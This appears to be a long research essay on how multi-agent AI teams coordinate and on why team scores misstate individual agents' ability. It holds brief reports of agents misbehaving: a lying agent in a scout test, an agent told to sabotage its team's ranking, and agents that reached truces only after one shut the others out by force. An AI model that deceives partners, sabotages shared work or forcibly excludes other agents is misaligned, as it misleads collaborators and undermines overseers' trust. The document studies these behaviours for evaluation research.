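Suppose an agent hears ten claims, each from a single source, of which five are true and five are false. If it believes each claim with probability *t*, it correctly judges on average 5*t* of the true claims and 5(1 − *t*) of the false ones, a total of five whatever the value of *t*. If most of the claims were true, the agent would do best to believe them all, but it would then have no defence against a liar.

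To do better, the agent has to trust some claims more than others, and it can decide which partly by checking whether other sources contradict a claim or just don't mention it. In the emergency task, the other agents have no information about the dam, so their silence isn't evidence against the report. In the scout test, two scouts describe the same road and disagree with the liar. An agent could accept a claim that nobody contradicts, even if it counts against the group's favourite option, and doubt one that two independent sources dispute.

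This rule fails when the only witness is lying. People partly deal with that problem through reputation and through institutions that test claims, such as courts and peer review. Anthropic notes that agents mostly lack an equivalent. An agent that meets another for the first time has no record of whether the other's earlier claims were true, and an agent caught lying may have no reputation to lose.

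Trust also doesn't help if nobody mentions a fact. If the agent that knows about the dam says nothing, its partners can still send people over the bridge, however much they trust it. Someone has to ask what the others know, or the agent has to volunteer the information.

### The reasoning was there

The low team scores on the puzzles and the hidden profiles are poor evidence about individual reasoning. Agents solved most of the problems when they had all the facts, and GPT-4.1 went from 4% to 93% when its partners had to reveal their facts. The agents lacked the skill of asking for facts, sharing them and checking claims, or at least the habit of using it. Anthropic found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement is not proof, but the models did not reliably act on this unless prompted.

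The large Silo-Bench teams are an exception, because a single agent with fifty agents' worth of data usually failed on the harder levels too. A high solo score on an easy puzzle shows that the team's failure came from the conversation, but it doesn't show how hard a problem the agent could solve alone.

Some of the missing skills also matter to an agent working alone. Sun and colleagues let solo agents review their answers once, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score from 0.90 to 0.95. The whole gain came from path tasks, where the agent retraced its route and removed invalid detours. GPT-5 did not improve because its score was already nearly perfect. A model that accepts a partner's answer without recomputing it may therefore also leave mistakes in its own answers.

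Asking matters more when an agent's user has left something out than when the agent has every relevant file. An agent researching a question alone on the web still has to decide which of two contradictory pages to believe. A poor score in the scout test therefore suggests that an agent may also have trouble when it works alone.

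## Strong and weak agents in mixed teams

Most of the teams described so far consisted of copies of one model. When members differ in ability, a team score can understate what the best agent can do and overstate what the weakest can do.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found a large effect of this kind with three older, small models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, GPT-4o-mini alone answered 82.6% correctly, and neither of the other two models reached 56%. A team of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two copies of a weaker model scored 58.8% after a debate. The team's score understates what GPT-4o-mini can do alone by about 24 points, and overstates what the weaker model can do.

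The debate caused less than a third of the drop. A majority vote on the agents' first answers scored only 65.8%, because the two weaker agents could outvote the stronger one. Debating then lowered the score by another 7 points. A strong agent can therefore look weak in a mixed team even if no agent changes its answer.

### Teams with an expert

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied teams of four different models. Each agent first answered privately, and then the four talked for four rounds without assigned roles. The team's answer was the majority vote of their final answers. Each team answered 100 questions from one of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (academic knowledge), GPQA Diamond (science), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and MATH-500.

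For each question, the expert was an agent that had answered correctly in private or, if none had, the model with the best overall score. Some teams learned who the expert was before they started talking.

| Benchmark | Weakest member | Best member | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 69.0% | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
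| GPQA Diamond | 53.5% | 78.0% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 32.5% | 52.0% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5% | 29.0% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 33.5% | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

Teams that knew who the expert was lost 4% to 24% compared with the last column, not up to 41.1% as Pappu and colleagues write in their abstract. They calculated their range of losses, 6.3% to 41.1%, from the teams that did not know. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, those teams lost (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41.1%.

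The last column is also a higher standard than any single member met. Teams without a named expert scored 0.5 to 2 points below their best member on four benchmarks, which is within the noise for 100 questions, and 10.5 points below on MATH-500. Teams with a named expert beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, but this is weak evidence of good teamwork because naming the expert for each question revealed information from the answer key. On SimpleQA, the prompt also described the expert's answer as known to be correct.

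These benchmarks therefore provide only limited evidence that a team's score understates its best member's ability, but strong evidence that it overstates its weakest member's. Without a named expert, the teams scored 15 to 30 points more than their weakest member. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.5's team scored 28%, compared with 12.5% for Sonnet alone and 29% for GPT-5 alone.

Discussion brought the teams' scores closer to those of their best members. On Humanity's Last Exam, a majority vote without discussion scored 14%, half of what the team scored with discussion. Discussion also beat voting on the other four benchmarks, by 2 to 7 points.

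### Averaging away what the expert knows

Teams did much worse than their expert on ranking exercises that Pappu and colleagues borrowed from psychology. In one, the agents imagine they have crash-landed on the Moon and rank 15 items by their value for survival. One agent, the expert, received NASA's reasoning about the items. The team's error is the total number of places by which its ranks differ from the official ones, so a random order averages about 75.

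The expert's error was 14.8 alone and 25.4 in a team that knew it was the expert. Naming the expert made no real difference, since teams that didn't know which member was the expert had an error of 25.1. When all four members had NASA's reasoning, the error was only 16.2, so discussion did little harm by itself. The other two exercises, a shipwreck and a student election, had similar results. All these teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models.

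The agents often looked for a middle position. In one conversation, the expert opposed moving a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled temperature. One agent wanted the heater in seventh place, and another proposed eighth as a compromise.

As an invented example, suppose an item belongs in 13th place. The expert puts it there, three other agents put it in 5th place, and the team takes the average:

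(13 + 3 × 5) / 4 = 7

With seven other agents instead of three, the average is (13 + 7 × 5) / 8 = 6, which is even further from the right place. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of two, four and eight, and the larger teams fell further behind their expert in all three exercises. Each team had only one expert, so the expert's share of the team shrank from a half to an eighth as teams grew. The experiment can't separate the effects of team size and the expert's share.

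In the Moon and election exercises, teams that proposed more compromises tended to fall further behind the expert, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. These are correlations, but an experiment with the prompt supports the same explanation. When agents were told to copy the expert's ranking unless they had a very strong reason not to, the error on the Moon exercise fell from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert's error alone was 13.6, so the instruction closed about two thirds of the gap, though mostly by telling the agents not to deliberate.

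Averaging also limits the damage a bad member can do. If three agents correctly put an item in 5th place and a saboteur puts it in 15th, the average is 7.5. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do worse, but the team's error hardly rose, though they ran each version only three times. The worst possible ranking may also be easier to resist than an honest mistake, since weaker agents in Wynn and colleagues' debates lowered their team's score without trying to.

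It would be hard to identify either the expert or the saboteur from the final ranking alone, because the team dilutes the contributions of both.

### Human groups and their best members

Human groups can do better than their best member. In 1989, Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black reported results from classes in which students took a test individually and then immediately took it again as a group. Both scores counted towards the course grade. Of 222 groups, 215 scored higher than their best member. Giving every student the group's score would therefore have overstated what even the best student could do alone in almost every group.

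Scott Tindale and James Larson objected in 1992 that total scores can hide what happens on each question. Suppose Ana answers questions 1 to 7 of a ten-question test correctly, and Ben answers questions 4 to 9 correctly. Between them, they answered nine correctly. If they score eight as a group, they beat Ana's seven but still miss at least one question that one of them had answered correctly.

Tindale and Larson therefore compared the groups with a rule called "truth wins", under which a group gets a question right whenever at least one member does. The groups in Michaelsen's data never reached that standard. They had gained because some members knew answers that others didn't, and there was no sign that they regularly found answers that no member had.

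The last column of the table applies the same standard as "truth wins", so human groups and AI teams both fall short of it. By total score, nearly all human groups beat their best member, while the AI teams without a named expert scored slightly or clearly below theirs.

However, Pappu and colleagues deliberately chose models of unequal ability. GPT-5 scored almost twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam as any of its teammates, so the teammates had less to add than a classmate of similar ability would. The students had also just answered the same questions, so some of their gain could have come from a second attempt.

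Pappu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which human groups performed as well as their expert once they knew who the expert was, but the AI teams in the ranking exercises did not. The researchers did not test human groups themselves.

### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

In the puzzles that Sun and colleagues split between two agents, neither agent can outvote the other, and each has facts that the other needs. Sun and colleagues paired GPT-4.1-nano, a weak model, with each of three stronger ones. They tested every pair in both orders, which explains the ranges in this table of average scores:

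| Stronger model | Two strong agents | One strong, one weak | Two weak agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.35 |

The mixed pairs scored closer to the strong pairs than to the weak ones, between 61% and 84% of the way from the weak pair's score to the strong pair's. For Sonnet 4.5, the mixed pair scored 0.73, above the midpoint of 0.61 between the weak and strong pairs. A likely reason is that one careful agent can ask for missing facts and check the result for both.

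The three mixed pairs also scored about the same, even though the strong models' own scores differed. Replacing a strong agent with the weak one lowered the score by about 0.08 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but by 0.18 to 0.23 with GPT-5. Mixed scores therefore understate the strongest model the most, and they barely distinguish the three strong models.

The understatement is even larger when measured against the strong model's solo score. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each scored higher alone than two strong agents did together.

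It's less clear that the mixed pair's score overstates what GPT-4.1-nano can do. The score is twice what two copies of that model achieve together, but the weakest models in the study scored about half as much in pairs as they did alone. If the same is true of GPT-4.1-nano, it would score about 0.7 alone, close to the mixed pair's score. That score would then overstate its ability to collaborate but not its ability to solve puzzles. Sun and colleagues tested only one weak model and call these results an existence proof.

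### When discussion makes a group worse

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who proposed PACE, also uses a simple model to work out when a discussion misleads more agents than it corrects.

Let *p* be the share of agents that have the right answer before a round of discussion. Let *a* be the chance that the round corrects a wrong agent, and *b* the chance that it misleads a right one. After the round, the share with the right answer is

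*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The first part counts agents that were right and stayed right, and the second counts agents that were wrong and switched to the right answer. Subtracting *p* gives the change in accuracy:

*a* − (*a* + *b*)*p*

The change is zero when *p* equals the conformity threshold,

*p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Talking makes a group worse if *p* starts above the threshold *p*\* and better if *p* starts below it.

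In the earlier debate example, *a* was 0.2 and *b* was 0.1. The threshold is 0.2 / 0.3, or 67%, which is why the group that started at 70% got slightly worse. A group that starts at 90% gains 2 points from corrected agents and loses 9 from misled ones, so its accuracy falls to 83% after one round, 78% after two and 75% after three. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55%, 59% and 61%, so both groups move towards 67%.

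The better group gets worse because it has many more right agents that can be misled than wrong ones that can be corrected. After many rounds, measurements of the two groups would be almost the same.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide counts that let us calculate both chances. Five GPT-4o agents answered questions from MMLU-Pro. When they disagreed, each agent answered again, once after reconsidering alone and once after seeing the others' answers. Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, so attributing every change in a debate to the other agents would greatly exaggerate their influence.

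Hao and colleagues then looked only at the agents that had kept their answer when alone. Seeing the others' answers led 349 of the 1,811 wrong agents to adopt the right answer and 295 of the 1,466 right agents to adopt a wrong one. This makes *a* 19.3% and *b* 20.1%, so the threshold is 48.9%. These agents started at 44.7% accuracy, slightly below the threshold, and the switches raised it to 46.4%.

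This result doesn't confirm the theory, because *p*\* calculated from a group's own switches always comes out above the starting accuracy if accuracy rose and below it if accuracy fell. The formula makes a real prediction only when applied to a different group. For example, with these values of *a* and *b*, a group that starts at 80% accuracy should fall to 68% in one round.

That prediction would probably fail, because the formula keeps *a* and *b* constant however many agents are right. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled which answers an agent saw from its four peers. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peer had the right answer, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In a group that is mostly right, discussion therefore corrects wrong agents more often than it would at constant rates, and probably misleads fewer right ones.

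*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) supports this with results from logic puzzles, where agents that started in a correct majority ended up right over 97% of the time. Good groups get worse by talking if the chances are constant, but a real group with a large correct majority may lose little or nothing.

The chance that agents starting in a wrong majority will correct themselves also depends on the model. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34% of cases and those on GPT-5 mini in 30%, compared with 3.6% for those on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model.

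### How each member looks after the discussion

In a mixed team, members can have different values of *a* and *b*, and therefore different thresholds. A strong agent receives more wrong answers from its partner than it gives, while a weak agent receives more right ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong agent working alone is right 90% of the time and a weak one 50%. Discussion corrects 30% of the strong agent's wrong answers and overturns 15% of its right ones. Discussion lowers an agent's accuracy when its solo accuracy is above a threshold, and raises it when below. The strong agent's threshold is 0.30 / 0.45, or 67%, so its accuracy falls from 90% to about 80%. For the weak agent, discussion corrects 50% of wrong answers and overturns 10% of right ones. Its threshold is 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 70%.

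| | Alone | After discussion | Observer's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 90% | 80% | 10 points too low |
| Weak agent | 50% | 70% | 20 points too high |
| Average of the two | 70% | 75% | |

The agents' final answers scored only 10 points apart, although the real difference in their ability is 40 points. The discussion was worthwhile because it raised the average score, but it made both agents' answers a worse guide to what they could do alone.

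The observer might also misjudge how each agent works. The strong agent would seem prone to errors that it had taken from its partner. The weak agent would seem to have reasoning skills when it had only recognised a better answer. Similarly, Sonnet 3.7 did well in the AI Village's games contest after copying another agent's choice of game.

Giving each agent its team's score can rank a weaker agent above a stronger one from another team. In the tests by Wynn and colleagues, a team of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two weaker agents scored 58.8%, while teams of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one weaker agent scored about 81%. The weaker agent in the second kind of team would therefore be rated 22 points above the GPT-4o-mini agent in the first, although GPT-4o-mini scored at least 27 points higher alone.

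## How organisation, training and newer models change the loss

The losses described so far come from particular models working under particular rules. Some shrank a great deal when researchers changed only the rules, for example by making agents reveal their facts or recompute an answer before accepting it. If better organisation, a little training or a newer model removes most of the remaining loss, a low team score reflects how and when researchers ran the test rather than a lasting limit of AI agents.

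### Five ways to arrange the same agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and their outputs were pooled at the end. "Centralised" teams had a lead agent that directed the others and checked their work. "Decentralised" teams had no lead, but their agents could message one another. "Hybrid" teams had both a lead and messages between peers.

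Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Instructions, tools and computing budget stayed the same throughout.

On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, decentralised teams scored 9.2% higher. On game planning, independent teams scored 70.0% lower than a single agent, and the other kinds of team scored at least 39% lower. These are relative changes, so a rise from 30% to 54% and a rise from 5% to 9% are both 80% gains.

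The tasks differ in how easily agents can divide them. One agent can look up a company's revenue while another looks up its debts. In a plan, each step depends on the steps before it, so agents can share little of the work. A team also had to divide a fixed budget among its members, and Kim and colleagues say this left each agent with too little capacity to reason or handle many tools.

The largest loss came from teams whose members never communicated, so false messages and overwritten files can't explain it. A more likely cause is that each member had only part of the budget for a job it couldn't usefully share with the others. An evaluator who judged the model by one member's work would underestimate it. Tran and Kiela's debaters looked weak for the same reason when they had to split 1,000 thinking tokens.

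Organisation also affected how much teams amplified errors. Kim and colleagues measured a factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. They attribute the difference to the lead agent, which could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer.

### The dispute over 45%

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score on tasks where a single agent already got more than 45% right. They argue that a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead.

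In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about this number, calling it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of validation tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repair) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). Their full statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases but explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting how well one will do.

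*PACE* gives reasons not to treat 45% as a fixed threshold. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the budgets in Kim and colleagues' study as only approximately matched, because the study capped iterations, and two systems with the same cap can use different numbers of tokens. If the single agent used more tokens than a losing team, PACE's rule would leave the comparison undetermined, since the extra tokens might explain the single agent's lead.

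The crossover also depends on the baseline. The debates that Choi and colleagues ran beat a single run but lost to a vote among separate answers. Against a stronger baseline, such as the vote, teams would stop helping at a lower level of solo accuracy.

The conformity threshold, the accuracy above which discussion makes a group worse, raises a further doubt. It is 45% only if a round of discussion is about 82% as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one, because

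0.82 / (0.82 + 1) = 0.45

That ratio need not hold for every model and task. The formula shows why the crossover might move, but it describes agents that compare answers to one question, so it can't give the crossover for agents that browse the web or repair software.

Chance can also make a threshold appear where there is none. Suppose teamwork has no effect, and single agents and teams both score 45% on average, with some luck in every score. Where the single agent was lucky and scored 55%, the team will usually score less, because it did not have the same luck. The reverse happens where the single agent was unlucky and scored 35%. A graph of these results would show teams helping below 45% and hurting above it. Chance is unlikely to produce a drop of 70%, so it could explain only part of what Kim and colleagues found.

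A solo score below 45% doesn't guarantee a gain either. MiniMax-M2 solved only 36% of the CooperBench tasks alone, yet pairs of MiniMax-M2 agents did far worse. Agents writing features for one program have more ways to clash than a team looking up separate financial facts.

### From separate work to shared code

Two of Anthropic's experiments show how much depends on whether the agents need each other's work. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents searched alone, each in a part of the code Anthropic assigned to it.

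With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. However, about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, where the separate agents had not been told to look. Counting only the core code, the team found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

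Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search anywhere. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because only 12 flaws were found by both. But the separate agents found only 21 flaws in total, so pooling the results would have added nine to the team's 266. Sharing a forum did these agents no visible harm, and if one missed a flaw, the others could carry on as before.

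In the other experiment, the game-building test, the agents did depend on one another. Anthropic gave each team of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. It compared five of its models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5.

To change the shared program, an agent had to open a pull request, which is a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the team merged. It also measured how much code the agents shared. For each file an agent worked on, it took the proportion written by other agents, then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files where the agent had written a larger share. Suppose an agent wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another. Other agents wrote 20% and 80% of these files,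 so the agent's score is

(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32

An agent that only worked on files of its own would score zero.

The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files but merged little of their work. Their teams of 80 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Larger teams merged a smaller fraction of their pull requests.

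Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged at a high rate while also having a fair amount of shared code, and even that amount was low in absolute terms. Sonnet 5 was the newest of the five models, but Anthropic's Sonnet models are smaller than its Opus models, so its success is hard to explain by general ability alone.

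Most of what the older models wrote was still in unmerged proposals, so judging them by the main version of the game would have missed it. More of the newer models' work reached the main version, which makes it a better record of what each agent wrote. But merged changes are not necessarily good. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves, which Anthropic attributes to the models' poor taste. Anthropic also does not report any game built by a single agent, so nobody can calculate a coordination loss from this test.

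Changing the instructions made little difference. Anthropic told some teams just to work together, gave others a list of the kinds of groups to form, such as programmers and play testers, and put others under an agent acting as chief executive. Kim and colleagues found much larger differences between arrangements, but they tested tasks with clear scores. Improving a game takes taste, and an agent without it can't do much to improve one by acting as chief executive.

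### Proving Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows a larger effect of organisation. Andrew Wiles proved in 1995 that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic wanted agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In several early attempts that failed, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated work. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

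The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had designed. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each theorem to the smaller theorems its proof needs, so agents can see which theorems are ready to prove and which must wait for others. When an agent finds a theorem too hard, it can split it into smaller ones for others to prove. Each proof has its own file, so agents can work in parallel without editing the same text. The platform also describes every theorem in plain language, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

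Anthropic says the graph not only coordinated the agents but also helped with memory degradation, a problem that a single agent would also face on a project this long. A single agent using Prove2Me might therefore have shown some of the same improvement. When Anthropic had agents build a C compiler, each one started in a fresh container with no knowledge of the project and spent a lot of time orienting itself. The engineer in charge told the agents to keep detailed notes and progress files, which served a similar purpose to the graph.

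Agents also caught one another's mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which exposed several false statements early. On the third day, one agent dropped a planned line of proof after another pointed out an error in it. Unlike the AI Village, this project made checking claims routine and used Lean, which rejected any invalid proof.

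### A thousand agents

Anthropic later repeated the task with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me. Martin describes a simpler setup in which one lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. The agents had only separate machines, general-purpose tools and a database that held their tasks and notes.

| | Run with Prove2Me | Run with 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead, 999 helpers |
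| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Model output | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Model | Internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Direction during the run | Occasional advice on priorities from people | 19 automatic reminders to the lead |

The second team finished about nine times as fast, but it had a considerable head start. Anthropic gave it the final theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas (minor theorems) that the first team had already proved. The first team received only a one-line statement of the goal and had to write the intermediate statements itself. It could, however, follow published mathematics and use Mathlib, a large library of Lean proofs, and it adapted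 106 files from two earlier projects.

The model, the starting material and the organisation all changed between the two runs, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Comparing the early failures with the Prove2Me run is more informative about organisation, because Anthropic credits the platform with the turnaround. An evaluator who stopped after the early attempts would have badly underestimated what a team of these agents could do.

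It is harder to say what one agent could have done, because Anthropic has reported no solo run of either task. In the second run, 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours, a total of 28,700 agent-hours, so one agent working at the same average pace would need more than three years. This is probably an overestimate, because some helpers may have spent much of their time waiting, and a lone agent would not have to read other agents' notes. But even an agent ten times as fast would need about four months.

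A single agent, however capable, would achieve close to nothing on a project this large in a day or two. The team result shows that the model can do all the reasoning the proof needs when the work is split into pieces, but not that one agent could keep track of the whole proof by itself.

### Folding a team back into one agent

Many companies use teams of agents for much smaller jobs, and Anthropic now advises some of them to go back to one agent. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), published in October, is about subagents, which handle parts of a job for a main agent. Cornelißen (2026) summarises the advice in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*. Many company systems resemble the firm's organisation chart, with separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns, each built by a different department.

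An agent has to summarise what it knows each time it hands work to another, and details get lost. Departments build subagents whose jobs overlap, and they add rules to the shared instructions until the rules contradict one another. Each department tests its own subagent, but nobody measures the overall result.

Anthropic recommends a single agent that looks up instructions and tools only when it needs them. In its customers' projects, this often worked better than a team of agents or a single agent with one enormous set of instructions, and it was usually cheaper and faster. One customer found the single agent about twice as fast as the team it replaced.

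This is weak evidence about the size of the loss. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and one customer's measurement may not be typical. The customers also made two changes at once, replacing the team with one agent and having that agent load its instructions on demand. A team whose members loaded their instructions on demand might have improved too.

If the invoice agent and the shipping agent both pass their own tests, the company may wrongly assume that the whole system works. Evaluators make the reverse error when they give each agent a zero because the merged program fails.

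### Training agents to work together

Companies train models mostly to carry out a user's request, and much less to work with other agents as colleagues. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) describes an attempt to train that skill directly, using a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

Four agents each received a whole number from 1 to 99 that the others couldn't see. They had to exchange messages until one of them submitted all four numbers in the right order. All four ran on the same copy of the model, so each training update changed them all. The team earned a reward for a correct list and lost some of it for every token it used.

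According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), the team succeeded 6.6% of the time on average during the first five of 75 training updates, and 82.3% during the last five. It also needed 37% fewer tokens per attempt. The trained team solved 26 of 32 problems (81%) that it hadn't seen in training, so it had not simply memorised answers. Hugging Face also published a version of the experiment for others to run, which costs about $50 in computing time and reached 60.9% on unseen problems after 50 updates.

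Extra attempts were a poor substitute for training. An untrained team that had eight tries at each problem succeeded 37.5% of the time and used about 103,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 8,000 for a single try by the trained team. The 37.5% is roughly what luck would produce. If each try has a 6.6% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

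1 − (1 − 0.066)⁸ = 42%

The untrained agents could therefore already do everything the task required, but they rarely did it all in one attempt. After training, they succeeded much more often. Some of what they learned may have had little to do with teamwork, such as calling the messaging tool correctly or remembering to submit an answer. Evaluators could test this by giving a single agent all four numbers before and after training. If its score barely changed, most of the gain would have come from better communication.

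Collecting four numbers is also much easier than agreeing on how two features of a program should fit together. The agents practised only with copies of themselves, so they may have picked up habits that would confuse a partner that runs on a different model. 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究：20美元，让多智能体协同任务成功率大涨11倍* (2026) reports that later posts in the series will use tasks that one agent can complete alone and will compare teams with single agents on the same budget.

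Training changes the model, unlike the prompts that Sun and colleagues used on their puzzles, so an 82.3% success rate after training does not fairly describe the untrained version. It is a better guide to what someone with $50 to spend on training could get the model to do.

### Better partners, less need for them

Newer models generally coordinate better, as GPT-5.5's smaller loss on CooperBench and Claude Mythos 5's lead in Anthropic's hidden-profile test suggest.

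Progress has been uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored only half as well on CooperBench in pairs as it did alone. In the test with contradictory instructions, some of Mythos 5's truces came only after one agent had shut the others out by force. Greater ability probably helps, but some models will still coordinate badly without suitable training or rules. Anthropic's conclusion that coordination does not emerge naturally from greater intelligence seems too strong for its own hidden-profile results, where scores rose with general ability.

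Kim and colleagues also found that, in their tests, more capable models scored higher under every arrangement, but teams were less likely to beat a single agent that was already doing well. A model may therefore become a better partner and still gain less from working in a team.

Suppose an older model solves 40% of a set of tasks alone. A perfectly coordinated team of its agents would solve 60%, but clashes and misunderstandings lower the actual team's score by 15 points, to 45%. A newer model solves 85% alone, and a perfectly coordinated team would solve 90%. Its agents coordinate better and lose only 7 points, so the actual team solves 83%.

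| | Alone | Perfect team | Lost to poor coordination | Actual team | Team minus solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 60% | 15 points | 45% | +5 points |
| Newer model | 85% | 90% | 7 points | 83% | −2 points |

The newer model wastes less than half as much as the older one, although it looks worse at teamwork if only the last column is considered. Its team result is also a better estimate of what one agent can do, because it is only 2 points too low, while the older team's result is 5 points too high. A team result can therefore become a better estimate of individual capability even as the reasons for using a team get weaker.

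The case for using a team gets weaker only on tasks that a single agent already does well. The same newer model might solve 20% of a harder set, where partners could add a lot. As models improve, people give them longer and harder jobs, so solo success rates may not keep rising in practice. In October 2026, Anthropic advised companies to merge their subagents into one agent, and in November it published the proof by 1,000 agents. The advice and the proof are compatible, because one agent can process a customer's return but would probably need months or years to write a proof of that size.

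## Estimating one agent's ability from a team's record

Suppose two agents each build one part of a program, and the team succeeds only if both parts work and fit together. The team succeeds in 25% of tasks. If each agent completes its part half the time, independently of the other, both parts are ready in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of tasks, so the agents lost nothing by working together. If each completes its part 70% of the time, both parts are ready in 49% of tasks, and clashes must have spoiled about half of those. In general,

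team success rate = *p*² × *f*

where *p* is each agent's success rate on its own part and *f* is the share of finished pairs that fit together.

One measurement can't determine two unknowns, which statisticians call an identification problem. Any *p* from 50% to 100% fits the result. The range is wider if the agents differ in ability, because a perfect agent and one that succeeds 25% of the time would also produce 25% without any clashes. Running the same team 10,000 times would measure the 25% more precisely but wouldn't rule out any of these explanations.

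Testing each part separately, as Mediratta and colleagues did, shows both *f* and how often each agent finished its part with a partner present. That rate may differ from what the agent would achieve alone, because the agent may have used tokens on messages or planned around something false that its partner told it.

### When one agent's result depends on the others

In statistics, interference means that one unit's outcome depends on what happens to other units in the study. For example, unvaccinated people are less likely to catch measles if their neighbours are vaccinated, so comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people within one town understates the vaccine's benefit. The term covers help as well as harm, so it is broader than the everyday sense of one agent damaging or blocking another's work.

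Suppose ten agents share a list of 50 jobs, and each normally finishes five. An evaluator gives five of the agents a new scaffold that makes them claim jobs faster. Those five now finish eight jobs each and the others finish two each, so the scaffold seems to make an agent four times as productive. But if all ten agents had it, they would still average five jobs each, because there are only 50 jobs. The comparison could also miss a real benefit. If the scaffold instead helped agents solve problems and they posted their solutions in the group chat, all ten might improve equally, and the comparison would show no benefit.

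Randomly choosing which agents get the new scaffold doesn't solve either problem. The evaluator could instead give the new scaffold to every agent in some workspaces and the old one to every agent in the rest, then compare the workspaces. That would measure the scaffold's effect on a team, but not what any member could do alone.

An agent that shares a workspace with nine others could get a different result depending on which of them are present, and there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. Its individual capability is its result when it works alone, which a run of the full team doesn't measure.

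### Running each agent alone

The evaluator can observe that case directly with solo runs. In the 25% example, the evaluator can have each agent build only its own part, alone in the workspace, and see whether it succeeds closer to 50% or 70% of the time.

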